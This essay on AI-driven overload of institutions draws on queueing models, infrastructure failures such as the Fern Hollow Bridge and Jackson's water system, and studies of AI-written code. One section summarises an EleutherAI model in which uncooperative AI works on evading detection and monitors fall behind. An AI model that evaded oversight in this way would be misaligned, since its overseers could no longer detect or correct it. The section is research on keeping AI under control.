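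In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. Any request still unanswered after four steps was sent again. The server recovered from a brief surge, but after a longer one its backlog grew without limit. Although new requests had returned to 30 per step, the server was spending its time on repeats of requests it had already answered. Making the programs that sent requests wait longer after each attempt prevented the failure. Handling first requests before repeats also prevented it, without the extra delay.

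Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace these failures to parts that each behave sensibly on their own. When one part adjusts to steady itself after a shock, it disturbs the others. Public agencies could disrupt one another in the same way if each reduced its own backlog by referring people to another agency.

Brooker (2021) recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Their familiarity with these problems makes it more plausible that institutions can fail in this way. But a program may repeat a request forever, while a person who waits too long often gives up, which reduces the load. If people start using AI agents to chase late replies, this effect could weaken.

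### When AI helps with the work

AI can add to institutions' load, but institutions can also use it to handle their work. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that reviews drafts written by AI. Most drafts need only a short review, but a few contain errors that the reviewer misses and that take a long time to correct later.

In the main example, a task done by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, but 15 percent of drafts come back and need about 2.3 more hours each. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but handling times become much less predictable. Their squared variation, the s in Kingman's formula, rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

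The effect of AI assistance on waits depends on how busy the team already was. If doing the work by hand would take half the team's time, AI lengthens the average wait from 0.55 hours to 0.71. If it would take 90 percent, AI shortens the wait from about 5 hours to about 3. The effect switches from longer to shorter waits at 76 percent. This result is reassuring about overload, because AI lengthens waits mainly for teams with slack and relieves teams close to saturation.

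A team that is already past saturation needs a larger saving. The five assessors have 42 hours of work a day and capacity for 35. If AI cut the average time per report from 3.5 hours to just under 3, the same 15 percent saving as in the example, they would still have almost 36 hours of work a day, even if they used it for every report. If it cut the average to 2.5 hours, they could keep up by using AI for 58 percent of reports. The average has to include time spent on later corrections, so an AI tool that writes a draft in seconds may not save enough time.

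Less reassuringly, it is rational in the model for a reviewer in a busy team to check only the drafts that look most suspicious, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one example, Bartolucci and Vivo increase the proportion of risky drafts, and the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11 percent chance that it contains an error to 33 percent. More errors then get through just as errors become more common. Someone who knew the threshold could also design submissions to fall below it, a possibility the paper leaves for later work.

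If another institution has to deal with the missed errors, AI will look more useful to the first institution than it is. The model leaves out how waiting affects demand, so it doesn't capture the retries described above. It also treats the quality of AI as fixed, though better AI systems would presumably make fewer errors and so reduce the corrections that cause most of the trouble.

### Capping the load

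Naito proposes a design called Flow-by-Flow to protect reviewers by limiting how much work they accept. The institution counts features of each submission, such as pages, patent claims and references. It compares each count with the usual figure from a fixed earlier period and combines the results into a score. A submission that exceeds the usual figure in several ways scores especially high, and a short section cannot compensate for a very long one. The design does not judge whether a submission is correct, because AI could make mistakes in judging this and human judges would use up the time that the design is meant to save.

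Submissions with a low score, from people who have not used up their allowance, go straight into the queue. For any other submission, a person whose identity the institution has checked must spend time waiting. Naito thinks a fee would not work instead, because one high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people.

The last part of the design is a cap on reviewing time, for example 100 hours a week. Staff review each submission to the proper standard, and when the hours run out they carry the rest over. If Q is the backlog in hours of work, A the new work admitted in a week and K the cap, then

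next week's Q = Q + A − K

or zero if that is negative. The cap guarantees that reviewers never work more than K hours, so they don't have to rush. It places no limit on Q. If the institution admits 120 hours of work a week and reviews for 100, the backlog grows by 20 hours every week. The cap protects the quality of decisions at the expense of the people waiting for them.

To limit the backlog as well, the institution has to restrict admission. If demand starts at capacity and grows by 30 percent a year, it can admit only 27 percent of submissions after five years and 7 percent after ten. Naito argues that the choice between rationing and an ever longer wait is at least visible, whereas a gradual decline in the quality of review is not.

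Naito's simulations suggest that the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The benefit disappears in most simulations if people learn to defeat the scoring within about six years. These figures come from assumed ranges rather than measurements, and Naito presents the design as a way to gain time. The analysis excludes fields where a machine can verify the work. For instance, a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language without a human examiner, so review capacity there could grow as fast as submissions do.

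### How failure spreads between systems

A cascade requires more than one overloaded queue. Suppose ten offices can each complete ten items a day, and when one closes, the others share its work equally. If each office receives 5 items a day, four can close and the remaining six will each receive about 8.3. If each receives 8, the second closure brings the others exactly to capacity. If each receives 9.2, a single closure overloads the remaining nine. The three cases look alike until an office closes, because all ten offices are keeping up with their work.

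In 2002 the physicists Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modelled such transfers on networks in which traffic takes the shortest route between any two points. They gave each point enough capacity for its normal traffic plus a fixed percentage. When a point failed, its traffic moved to other routes, and any point that now exceeded its capacity failed too. In networks where a few points carried much of the traffic, losing one of them could bring down a large part of the network, while losing a random point usually did little damage. In public services, the equivalent of a heavily used point might be a national identity register or a large cloud company.

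Ian Dobson and colleagues, who study blackouts, used a simpler model in 2005. Components begin with random loads, and each failure adds a fixed amount of load to the others. The cascade depends mainly on R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. When R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures, including itself, which is two when R is 0.5, ten when R is 0.9, and a hundred when R is 0.99. The formula has the same shape as the one for waiting times, so a slow rise in R has little effect until R is close to 1. When R is above 1, a cascade may spread through most of the system, though many still die out early. When R is 1.2, a standard calculation gives each initial failure about a 31 percent chance of starting a cascade that spreads widely.

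An earlier model by Dobson and colleagues simulated a power grid in which demand grew slowly and engineers strengthened the lines that failed in each blackout. Growth used up spare capacity and repairs restored some of it, so the grid stayed near the point where large blackouts become common. This partly supports the overload claim. A system whose managers add capacity only after failures may stay fragile permanently, but the repairs also keep it from getting steadily worse.

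Failures can also pass between different kinds of system. In the Italian blackout of 2003, the loss of power stations disabled communications equipment, which disrupted the control of more power stations. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this in 2010 with two random networks in which each point depends on a partner in the other network. A point fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network.

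If each point has four links on average, a single network of this type keeps a large connected part until about 75 percent of its points are gone. Two interdependent networks collapse after the loss of 39 percent. At that threshold, the share of points in the working part drops abruptly from about 31 percent to zero.

That result relies on complete dependence, in which a point cannot work even briefly without its partner. The same research group found that collapse becomes gradual when enough points can function alone. Hospitals have backup generators and courts can keep paper files, so institutions probably depend on one another less tightly than points do in the model. AI could tighten that dependence if offices that once had a manual alternative come to rely on the same few AI companies.

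Even in computing, where connections are close, overload doesn't usually spread as in these models. Huang and colleagues list cascading overload as the sustaining cause in only two of the 21 incidents in their main table. (Power failures that followed years of neglected maintenance are better evidence for physical systems.)

### Warning signs of a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change causes a large shift that is hard to reverse. In the retry example, the tipping point is a backlog of 50 items. Because failure near such a point can be sudden, researchers have looked for early warning signs.

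In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach some kinds of tipping point. Measurements then fluctuate more, and each one resembles the previous one more closely. Queues similarly recover more slowly near capacity. Jacobson notes that the time a queue takes to clear grows with 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the load divided by capacity. An office at 99% of capacity therefore takes 2,500 times as long to clear a queue as it would at 50%. Managers could watch for approaching overload by tracking how long the office takes to recover from each busy week.

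Such signals have a mixed record. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that some ecological models shift abruptly without any of them. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and found that those that collapsed by chance often seemed to show warning signs beforehand. This casts doubt on studies that choose their cases because a collapse occurred. In 2016 Sarah Burthe and colleagues tested the signals on long-term ecological records and found that they did not consistently predict abrupt change.

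The signals would also give no warning of a surge from outside. An office with a load of 8 might show no sign of trouble until 60 extra items arrive on one day. Knowing in advance how large a surge the office could absorb would be more useful. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) estimates this for computer services by combining queueing formulas with simulations. A public agency could try the same, but it would need records of how long items take and how many come back.

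### A model of control over AI

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has published a model of whether people can keep control of AI as it does more of the work of building its successors. The model concerns AI developers, not public institutions, but the problem is related because the people and AI systems that look for misbehaviour have to keep up with a growing number of ways AI can misbehave.

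The model divides AI labour into two pools. Cooperative work makes later AI systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work makes them harder to oversee. The uncooperative share, q, changes at the rate

change in q = γ × (u − q)

where u is the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour and γ is the speed at which new labour replaces old. The value of u depends on accidental "leakage", which occurs when well-intentioned developers or cooperative AI produce uncooperative AI by mistake. It also depends on how well uncooperative AI reproduces its own traits, and on how much misbehaviour developers have found and fixed. Uncooperative AI works on evading detection. Even without any evasion, more automation creates new kinds of failure for monitors to find.

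With EleutherAI's central estimates, q begins at 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent, above the 10 percent that the group treats as high risk. Either tripling the effort on monitoring or fixing known problems six times as fast would keep q below 10 percent. Faster fixing alone could not get it below about 8 percent, because developers can only fix problems they have found.

EleutherAI acknowledges that these results depend on weakly supported estimates. In the model, all misbehaviour passes to the next generation of AI, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it did, q would settle at about 1.5 percent.

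Failure in the model is mostly gradual, unlike the failure of a queue near capacity. But EleutherAI points out that this is partly because the model keeps its rates constant, and that a sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. The model also sets no limit on how much misbehaviour the cooperative side can suppress. If monitors could become saturated, they would catch a smaller share of misbehaviour as the total grew, which might create a threshold like the one in the retry example. Without such a limit, the model describes a contest between monitoring and evasion and provides little evidence about overload.

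Its findings on warning signs are similar to those from ecology. About 35 percent of the simulated futures end well. Among those where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, 60 percent end well, compared with 29 percent of those where it is higher. A high rate is therefore a reason for alarm. But a low rate cannot establish safety, because for every good future there is a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good one's throughout.

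### Why institutions differ from power lines

The main objection to applying these models is that an overloaded institution, unlike a power line, can respond by turning away work, handling the most important cases first or hiring more staff. An overloaded line also shuts down completely, whereas an overloaded court usually becomes slow but keeps working. In the example of the ten offices, the nine that remained would be overloaded, but none would have to close.

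Even power grids are less vulnerable than the models suggest, because their operators can cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. Motter showed in 2004 that removing some lightly used parts of a network right after the first failure could greatly shrink the cascade. Institutions do much the same when they refuse work.

Each response changes a different quantity in the models:

| Response | What it changes | What can go wrong |
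|---|---|---|
| Hiring, or using AI to help | Capacity rises | New staff need training, and AI errors return as corrections |
| Refusing work or adding friction | Load falls | People go to other offices, which raises R |
| Putting urgent work first | The order of work changes, but not the total | Staff must be able to tell what is urgent |
| Handling first requests before repeats | Fewer new people wait long enough to reapply | Staff may not recognise repeats |
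| Taking less care | Handling time falls | More decisions come back as appeals or complaints |

Triage doesn't reduce the total load, but it can greatly shorten the wait for urgent items. Suppose one of the nine items arriving each day at the office is urgent. If staff take items in order, the average wait is 0.9 days. If they always take the urgent ones next, those wait only 0.1 days on average, and the others wait a full day. Even at a load of 12, the urgent items would still be handled quickly while the backlog of others grew. An institution can therefore be badly overloaded and still protect the people in most danger. This is probably the best reason to doubt that overload would lead to mass death.

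However, triage has to be quick and accurate. If sorting took fifteen minutes per report, twelve reports would take up three of the five assessors' combined 35 hours a day. AI may also help people make every request sound urgent, which would make sorting slower and less reliable.

Taking less care can increase the backlog it was meant to reduce. If the assessors hurried through twelve reports a day, they would have no slack. If just 5 percent of reports then came back because of mistakes, the load would rise to 12.6 a day and the backlog would grow again.

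Responding to rising load also takes time. Oliva's bank needed nearly two years to recognise a shortage, hire people and train them fully. If load grows by 10 percent a year from 8 items a day, it reaches a capacity of 10 after about 28 months, so a manager who started that process when the growth began would finish with months to spare. At 30 percent a year, load reaches capacity in ten months, and the same manager would be too late.

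## Records of deferred maintenance in physical infrastructure

Physical infrastructure has the longest record of how slow decline usually ends. Models can't establish this, though they can show that a weakened system has a breaking point. Bridges, pipes and power stations deteriorate over decades when their owners postpone upkeep, and after a serious failure, official investigators often reconstruct what went wrong year by year. These failures came mostly from a lack of money and staff, without a surge of new work, so they are evidence about how weakened systems fail and recover, but not about whether AI will weaken them.

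### The size of the backlog

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) has graded the country's infrastructure since 1998. ASCE's *2025 Report Card for America's Infrastructure* gave it a C overall, with grades from B for ports to D for stormwater and transit, and estimated a ten-year investment shortfall of $3.6 trillion. *US Infrastructure Grade Improves to a C on ASCE Report Card*, in the construction trade magazine ENR, gives $3.7 trillion and explains the calculation. ASCE estimates that bringing all 18 categories up to a B would cost $9.1 trillion, then subtracts the spending it expects at current funding levels. ASCE chose the B target, and a lower one would make the gap smaller.

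Civil engineers also have an interest in the figure, since they design and build what the money would pay for. In American Infrastructure's *Infrastructure's Upward Momentum Reflected in Report Card*, the chair of the responsible committee says ASCE has been "very successful" in talking to elected officials about the problem. The economists Gilles Duranton, Geetika Nagpal and Matthew Turner argued in a 2020 working paper that most American transportation infrastructure is not deteriorating, and that interstate highways had become smoother over the previous generation. ASCE's own grade of C was also its highest so far.

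The maintenance backlog in England's National Health Service (NHS) is closer to a list of actual repairs. BCIS's *Cost to clear NHS backlog maintenance nears £16 billion* (2025) puts it at £15.9 billion for the 2024/25 financial year, up from £9.2 billion five years earlier, or growth of about 11.5 percent a year. High-risk repairs are growing faster than the rest, and rose by 27.8 percent in a single year to £3.5 billion, according to HEFMA's *Critical risk backlog soars in latest ERIC data*. The King's Fund, a health think tank, notes in *Growing structural fault line in the cost to repair NHS buildings and kit* that the total backlog exceeds the year's entire capital budget for buildings and equipment.

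Some of this growth probably reflects higher prices rather than worse buildings. The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines British public spending, found a backlog of at least £49 billion across government property. Departments blame both the rising cost of building work and past underinvestment, according to the NAO's *Government building maintenance backlog is at least £49 billion, spending watchdog says*.

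### Why postponed repairs cost more

Delaying a cheap repair raises costs when the fault damages something expensive. A blocked drain costs little to clear, but the water it diverts may rust a steel beam, and whatever the weakened beam supports may eventually collapse.

The best-known rule of thumb for the cost of deferred maintenance is the "law of fives", which the Dutch engineer W. R. de Sitter proposed in the 1980s for concrete structures. It holds that one dollar spent on good design and construction saves five dollars of preventive maintenance later. If the owner neglects that maintenance, repairs cost 25 dollars once corrosion has begun, and major reconstruction costs 125. The round numbers look more like an expert's generalisation than a measurement, and people now quote the rule for buildings, roads and pipes in general.

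The rule also omits time, which an owner needs to know before deciding whether to wait. A fivefold increase over ten years is a rise of about 17 percent a year, far more than a government pays to borrow. Over forty years it is only about 4 percent a year, and postponing the repair might be sensible if the money could do more good elsewhere. The Cabinet Office estimate that the NAO cites is more useful here. It holds that postponing maintenance can raise costs by more than 50 percent over two to four years, or roughly 11 to 22 percent a year. If that is typical, delay is an expensive way to borrow. But the estimate describes what can happen, and an owner with a long list of repairs needs to know which of them will behave this way. (Software engineers have a similar problem with technical debt.)

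### The Fern Hollow Bridge

The Fern Hollow Bridge carried about 21,000 cars a day over a park in Pittsburgh. At 6:37 a.m. on January 28, 2022, it fell about 100 feet, taking a bus and four cars with it. A fifth car drove off the edge. Of the nine people in the vehicles, at least four were injured and none died. Traffic was lighter than usual because snow had delayed the schools.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) traces the collapse to blocked drains. The builders used a steel that forms a dense, protective layer of rust, but only if the steel regularly dries out. Water from the blocked drains ran down the bridge's legs, and wet debris collected at the bottom. The protective layer never formed there, and the legs slowly rusted away.

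In 2005 inspectors recorded holes of up to two by four inches in the leg that later failed, and by 2015 they were recording holes a foot square. From 2007 to 2021, all but one inspection report recommended repairing the legs. In 2009 the city planned to coat the legs against rust but postponed the work, citing the weather. Investigators found no evidence that anyone ever did it.

Pennsylvania codes bridge repairs from 0 (critical) to 5 (routine). Pittsburgh did carry out the repairs that inspectors coded 0 or 1, including those to damaged weight-limit signs, a corroded light pole and a loose brace. Inspectors coded repairs to the legs 2 and to the drains 5. The legs should have ranked higher, because the whole bridge depended on them, but the inspection plans did not list them among the parts whose failure could bring it down. This triage error kept the most important repair off the urgent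 list for years.

The bridge stayed open because of another mistake, a 2014 calculation that it could safely carry vehicles of up to 26 tons. The engineers assumed three inches of asphalt when there were nearly six, used a figure for the legs' strength that applied only if the braces worked, and averaged the missing steel over the whole length of each leg. According to the NTSB, correct figures would have given a limit below three tons, which would have required the city to close the bridge.

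Pittsburgh had no schedule for cleaning the Fern Hollow Bridge's drains and no staff of its own to do it. From 2018 to 2021 the city spent a total of $1.2 million on inspecting, maintaining and repairing its bridges. WITF's *Fern Hollow Bridge reopens less than a year after its collapse* (2022) puts the number of city bridges at 147, which works out to about $2,000 per bridge per year. The replacement alone cost $25.3 million, about as much as the city would have spent on all its bridges in 84 years at that rate. The comparison overstates the cost of neglect, since the old bridge was almost fifty years old and would have needed replacing eventually.

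The Fern Hollow bridge collapsed under an ordinary load, without any unusual event to trigger it. The bus weighed about 22 tons, less than the posted limit. In a computer model, the bridge without rust could carry all the vehicles on it that morning, even with the extra asphalt. Kasirzadeh's scenario of 2040 doesn't include this kind of comparison between a weakened system and a sound one under the same load.

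PennDOT, the state's transportation department, used emergency procedures to reopen the crossing in 11 months. Such a project might normally take four to five years. Pittsburgh updated its calculations for its other road bridges, closed one in 2023 and restricted traffic on two more. In the year to July 2023, it spent more on inspection and upkeep than in the previous four years combined. This supports Jedlička's argument that institutions react once something harms them, although the reaction came after 15 years of written warnings.

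### Jackson's water system

In Jackson, Mississippi, the neglect affected the whole public water system, which serves about 160,000 people. The Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (EPA OIG) published two investigations. *Lack of State Financial Support and Local Capacity Prolonged Jackson, Mississippi Drinking Water Issues* (2024) focuses on money and staff, and *State Program Deficiencies and Inadequate EPA Oversight of State Enforcement* (2024) focuses on missed warnings.

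The signs were hard for residents to miss. From 2017 to 2021 the pipes broke more than 7,300 times, almost four times the rate the industry considers acceptable. One broken pipe leaked at least four million gallons a day for years. In a podcast about the findings, EPA OIG (2025) counted about 1,570 boil-water notices over roughly eight years, or more than one every two days.

Very little of this reached federal officials. State inspectors visited regularly, but all except one of their reports from 2015 to 2020 listed at most one serious deficiency. In February 2020, when they inspected the system with a federal team on site, they recorded 18. The state also entered no violations into the national database from 2012 to 2017. The EPA uses that database to decide which water systems need attention first, so a system in serious trouble looked like one with few problems. As at Fern Hollow, people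 were setting priorities based on wrong information.

The main treatment plant had far too few staff. Operators often worked more than twelve hours a day, seven days a week, but the plant still sometimes ran without a certified operator. The maintenance manager was often the only person assigned to maintenance, so operators had to do some of that work. A new $2.7 million system for preventing corrosion kept breaking down because nobody maintained it properly, and the city had to pay for deliveries of liquid chemicals instead.

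Money problems made the shortage worse. Defective meters kept the city from billing accurately, which reduced its water revenue, and it paid operators below the market rate. Between 2016 and 2021 Jackson received nearly $52 million in loans from a joint federal and state fund. Federal law forbids using that fund for operation and maintenance, so the city could use the loans to pay for installing equipment but not for the staff to keep it working.

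In February 2021, a freeze left tens of thousands of customers without safe water, some for weeks. In August 2022, record rain flooded the reservoir and changed the chemistry of the water entering the plant. The operators could not adjust the treatment, pressure fell, and around 150,000 people had no running water. The governor and the president declared an emergency on August 30. Pressure returned on September 6, and people could stop boiling their water on September 15.

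The state health department had known about problems at the plant for years. Its officials believed they could not act in the city's place without a court settlement or a declared emergency, and they waited for an emergency so they could use other sources of money. If outside help depends on an emergency, it cannot arrive until a slow decline has become a disaster.

After the failure, water returned to the taps within about a week. Congress provided $600 million, more than eleven times what Jackson had borrowed in the previous six years. A federal court put an outside manager in charge in November 2022, and the system failed again in a freeze that December. By late 2026, the city still had no permanent way of running the system. Rozier (2026), in *Receiver in charge of turning around Jackson's water system...*, reported in September that the manager's organisation was proposing a sale. A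 month later, Howell (2026), in *JXN Water releases water system transition plan*, reported that the manager was recommending a public authority.

### South Africa's power cuts

South Africa's electricity shortage lasted much longer and affected a country of about 60 million people. In 1998 a government white paper warned that the state power company, Eskom, would use up its spare generating capacity by about 2007. The government still kept Eskom from building new power stations for several years, hoping that private companies would build them. Those companies built very little, and widespread power cuts began almost exactly when the white paper had predicted.

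Eskom then ran its old coal stations harder and repeatedly postponed their maintenance to avoid further power cuts. The five assessors made the same choice when they skipped their daily hour of upkeep. Two large new stations, Medupi and Kusile, opened years late with design faults, and corruption drained money from the company. The share of Eskom's generating capacity available for use fell from about 85 percent around 2010 to about 55 percent in 2023. Engineers hired by the National Treasury to examine the stations blamed poor maintenance and an overly complex management structure.

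With so little reserve capacity, almost any breakdown could cause a shortage. In October 2022, for instance, part of a chimney failed at Kusile and put three generating units out of service for about a year. Eskom cut power on more than 300 days in 2023, often for several hours at a time. Early that year, the central bank estimated that the cuts would reduce economic growth by up to two percentage points.

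But Eskom kept the national grid from collapsing by cutting off areas in rotation so that supply never fell too far below demand. Simple blackout models leave out this option. The rationing greatly harmed businesses and households, but recovery from a nationwide blackout could have taken weeks.

Power cuts then became much less frequent. In 2023 the government promised Eskom 254 billion rand in debt relief, about $14 billion at the time. Eskom took stations out of service for overdue repairs and returned the damaged units at Kusile to service. Meanwhile, households and companies had installed several gigawatts of solar panels. From late March 2024 South Africa went ten months without power cuts. In the financial year to March 2025 Eskom cut power on 13 days, compared with 329 the year before. A system that has declined for more than fifteen years can therefore improve within two, at least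 if the worst of the damage is repairable.

### Help from outside

Infrastructure in Pittsburgh and Jackson deteriorated for years, failed suddenly and recovered with outside help. Jackson seems to have passed Douglas and Cotton-Barratt's critical threshold, since poor billing had reduced the income it needed for repairs. South Africa fits this pattern less well, because it rationed power for years and most of the help came from within the country, though from outside Eskom. That counts against the idea that a whole nation needs a rescuer from outside. Still, South Africa had a working treasury and could import solar panels from a normally functioning world economy.

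None of the three cases spread into a lasting national breakdown. Lebanon has come closer to one, but mainly because the state could no longer pay for fuel, so it is a poor example of what neglected repairs can do by themselves. After its financial crisis began in 2019, the state power company's supply fell to a few hours a day or less, and many people came to depend on private diesel generators.

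Help would be much scarcer if many places failed at once. The Fern Hollow Bridge reopened quickly partly because state and federal specialists gave it priority. PennDOT's *State Employees Honored for Replacement of Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh* states that the federal money did not come at the expense of other critical projects in the region, but the specialists' time was harder to expand. As a PennDOT official told WITF, "You can only have so many emergencies." If ten bridges had fallen in the same month, they could not all have had priority. Pittsburgh was already struggling to recruit, and some of its advertised jobs attracted no applicants.

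Jackson's $600 million came to about $3,750 per resident. The same amount per person across the United States would be roughly $1.3 trillion. The federal government could borrow that over several years, but it could not quickly train enough water operators and engineers to spend it well. In a widespread failure, a shortage of skilled workers would probably limit repairs before a shortage of money did.

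Physical infrastructure rarely fails in many places at once, because bridges rust at different rates and a flood hits one region at a time. Most places can therefore usually help the few that fail. AI could weaken this protection by increasing the load on institutions in many places within months. Overloaded institutions may also attract less help, since a court's declining standards don't lead to an emergency declaration the way a collapsed bridge or a dry tap does.

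### The assets that did not fail

Investigators study failures, so their reports can't show how often neglect leads to one. The NTSB says about 7 percent of American bridges, more than 40,000, are officially rated in poor condition. The rating describes how far a bridge has deteriorated and does not mean it is unsafe. Very few bridges rated poor collapse in any year. After the Fern Hollow collapse, investigators examined ten similar Pennsylvania bridges that were still standing and found debris, bad drainage and rust on them too, though less severe.

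Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Someone who read Pennsylvania's bridge inspection reports in 2021 would have found unfinished repairs at many bridges, but little to indicate that Fern Hollow would be the one to collapse. To measure the danger, researchers would have to follow a large group of neglected assets from the start, count how many failed, and compare the result with a group in good repair. A similar bridge in West Virginia, designed by the same engineer and built in 1972, offers one comparison with Fern Hollow. Its drains looked recently cleaned, its vulnerable steel had a protective coating, and an inspector described its condition as fair. The contrast supports the NTSB's explanation of the collapse, but one pair of bridges can't establish how often neglect leads to failure.

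Investigations may also make decline seem to end more suddenly than it usually does, because investigators are more likely to come when a bridge collapses or a city runs out of water than when a service gets a little worse each year. The English hospitals may be more typical of neglect. The King's Fund points out that corridors flood and hospitals lose the use of operating theatres. The health service still treats patients, however, and its failure can't be dated to a particular day.

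## Studies of technical debt and AI-written code

Software becomes harder to change as quick fixes accumulate, and its owners put off cleaning it up, much as cities put off painting steel bridges. Programmers call the result technical debt. Studies of technical debt bear on the overload claim more directly than records of neglected bridges do, because AI writes a growing share of new software and researchers can compare projects before and after they adopted AI.

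### Principal and interest

In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing the first version of a program to borrowing money. "A little debt speeds development", he wrote, as long as the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. If they never do, it can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. In a later video, which Schwarz transcribed, Cunningham said he had coined the metaphor to explain why his team was refactoring WyCash, a program for managing investments. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. By debt he meant the gap between the code and what the team had since learned about its subject, not careless work.

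The principal is the work it would take to put the code right. The interest is the extra effort that every later change takes until someone does that work. Suppose a tangled payroll program would take 20 days to clean up, and until then each change takes three days instead of two. At ten changes a year, the interest is ten days a year, so after two years the clean-up would have saved as much time as it took. If nobody changes the program, there is no interest. *How financial interest charges differ from interest charges on technical debt* stresses that, unlike interest on a bank loan, this interest depends on whether and how people work with the system. AI could therefore increase the interest on old debt by increasing the number of changes, unless it also made each change easier.

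Researchers can seldom observe principal or interest directly, so they measure other things:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Branches, loops and other structures that make code hard to follow | Whether the code is hard for an AI tool to follow |
| Duplication | The share of lines in copied blocks, usually of at least ten statements | Passages that do the same job in different ways |
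| Warnings | Possible bugs and weaknesses that a code checker finds without running the program | Bad overall design (and some warnings are false alarms) |
| Reverted changes | Changes that programmers accept and later undo | Problems that nobody notices soon |
| Later bug fixes | How often bug fixes alter a given set of lines | Bugs that nobody has fixed yet |

None of these would reveal a program that works well in normal conditions but fails in rare ones. Technical debt in such a program may cause problems all at once.

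### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A severe winter storm hit much of the United States from December 21, 2022, and all the large airlines cancelled flights. Most airlines were close to normal within a few days, but Southwest was still cancelling more than half of its flights on December 29, long after the weather had improved. Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights over the holidays and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation.

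Many of Southwest's planes fly from city to city without returning to a hub, so a cancelled flight can leave a crew far from its next flight. Software normally worked out which crew could fly which plane, but it planned ahead and could not sort out a large number of changes that had already happened. As cancellations piled up, Southwest lost track of where its crews were. Pilots and flight attendants phoned in to report their location, often waiting on hold for hours, while schedulers matched crews to planes by hand. New cancellations kept undoing the schedules they had just finished.

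This resembles the metastable failures of computer services, which continue after the original disturbance has ended. Southwest also recovered in a similar way, by cutting its schedule to about a third for several days and moving crews and planes into position. It flew almost normally from December 30.

The pilots' union had complained about the scheduling technology for years, and a smaller breakdown in October 2021 had caused more than 2,000 cancellations. The airline got through ordinary bad weeks with phone calls and manual scheduling, which probably made a better system seem less urgent.

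The collapse cost Southwest about $800 million before tax in the last quarter of 2022. A year later the Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty, about 30 times its previous record in a consumer protection case. Only $35 million of it was a cash fine, and the department later waived the last $11 million of that. Most of the rest was credit for compensating passengers. The penalty concerned jammed phone lines, late notices and slow refunds, not the software. In its own review, Southwest also blamed poor preparation for winter, including too little de-icing capacity. Still, an upgrade that let the software deal with past cancellations was ready within about two months, so fixing this particular weakness seems to have cost very little compared with the losses it contributed to.

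The failure stayed within one company, and other airlines carried some of its passengers. But software can also fail in many places at once, which bridges rarely do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in one day. Most American airlines recovered quickly, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software couldn't catch up. The update had exposed a weakness that caused Delta little trouble in normal times.

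### What happened to projects that adopted AI

The best evidence that AI adds to technical debt comes from He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of Cursor's settings files, then compared how these projects changed with how 1,380 similar projects without Cursor changed over the same months.

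In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added about three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. This gain disappeared after two months, but the technical debt remained. After adoption, code checker warnings were on average 30 percent higher and code complexity was 42 percent higher. Duplication rose by 7 percent, which could be due to chance.

The researchers also estimated that higher complexity and more warnings slow later work, which would make the debt self-reinforcing. By their figures, this slowdown can't fully explain why the gain disappeared, because canceling the speed that Cursor added would take about a threefold increase in complexity, far more than the projects experienced. Some developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

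Much of the rise in warnings came from the projects having more code. In a model that controls for size, Cursor has no significant effect on warnings, though complexity is still about 9 percent higher. This is some evidence against the view that AI writes worse code. Maintainers still have more work, because twice as much code of the same quality needs roughly twice the upkeep. Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer.

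*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, covers 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured in pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit for review. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the remainder was also due to AI.

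Code quality did not suddenly fall. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

The strain appeared in code review, where the company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and commented on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI reviewers' coverage rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent. Like the loan officers at Oliva's bank, the human reviewers gave each item less attention, but here AI took over part of the work. Whether the company expanded its capacity or lowered its standard depends on how good the AI reviewers are, and the figure it had chosen to watch, the number of merged changes, would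 not reveal a lower standard.

### Why the findings seem to clash

Reverts reveal early errors, because programmers usually undo a change that quickly breaks something. Technical debt causes problems later, when someone has to alter the code or when it runs under unusual conditions. Southwest's scheduling software might have passed any test based on reverts. The company study acknowledges that reverts do not measure maintainability, and it did not measure complexity, so it does not show whether the same kind of debt built up there.

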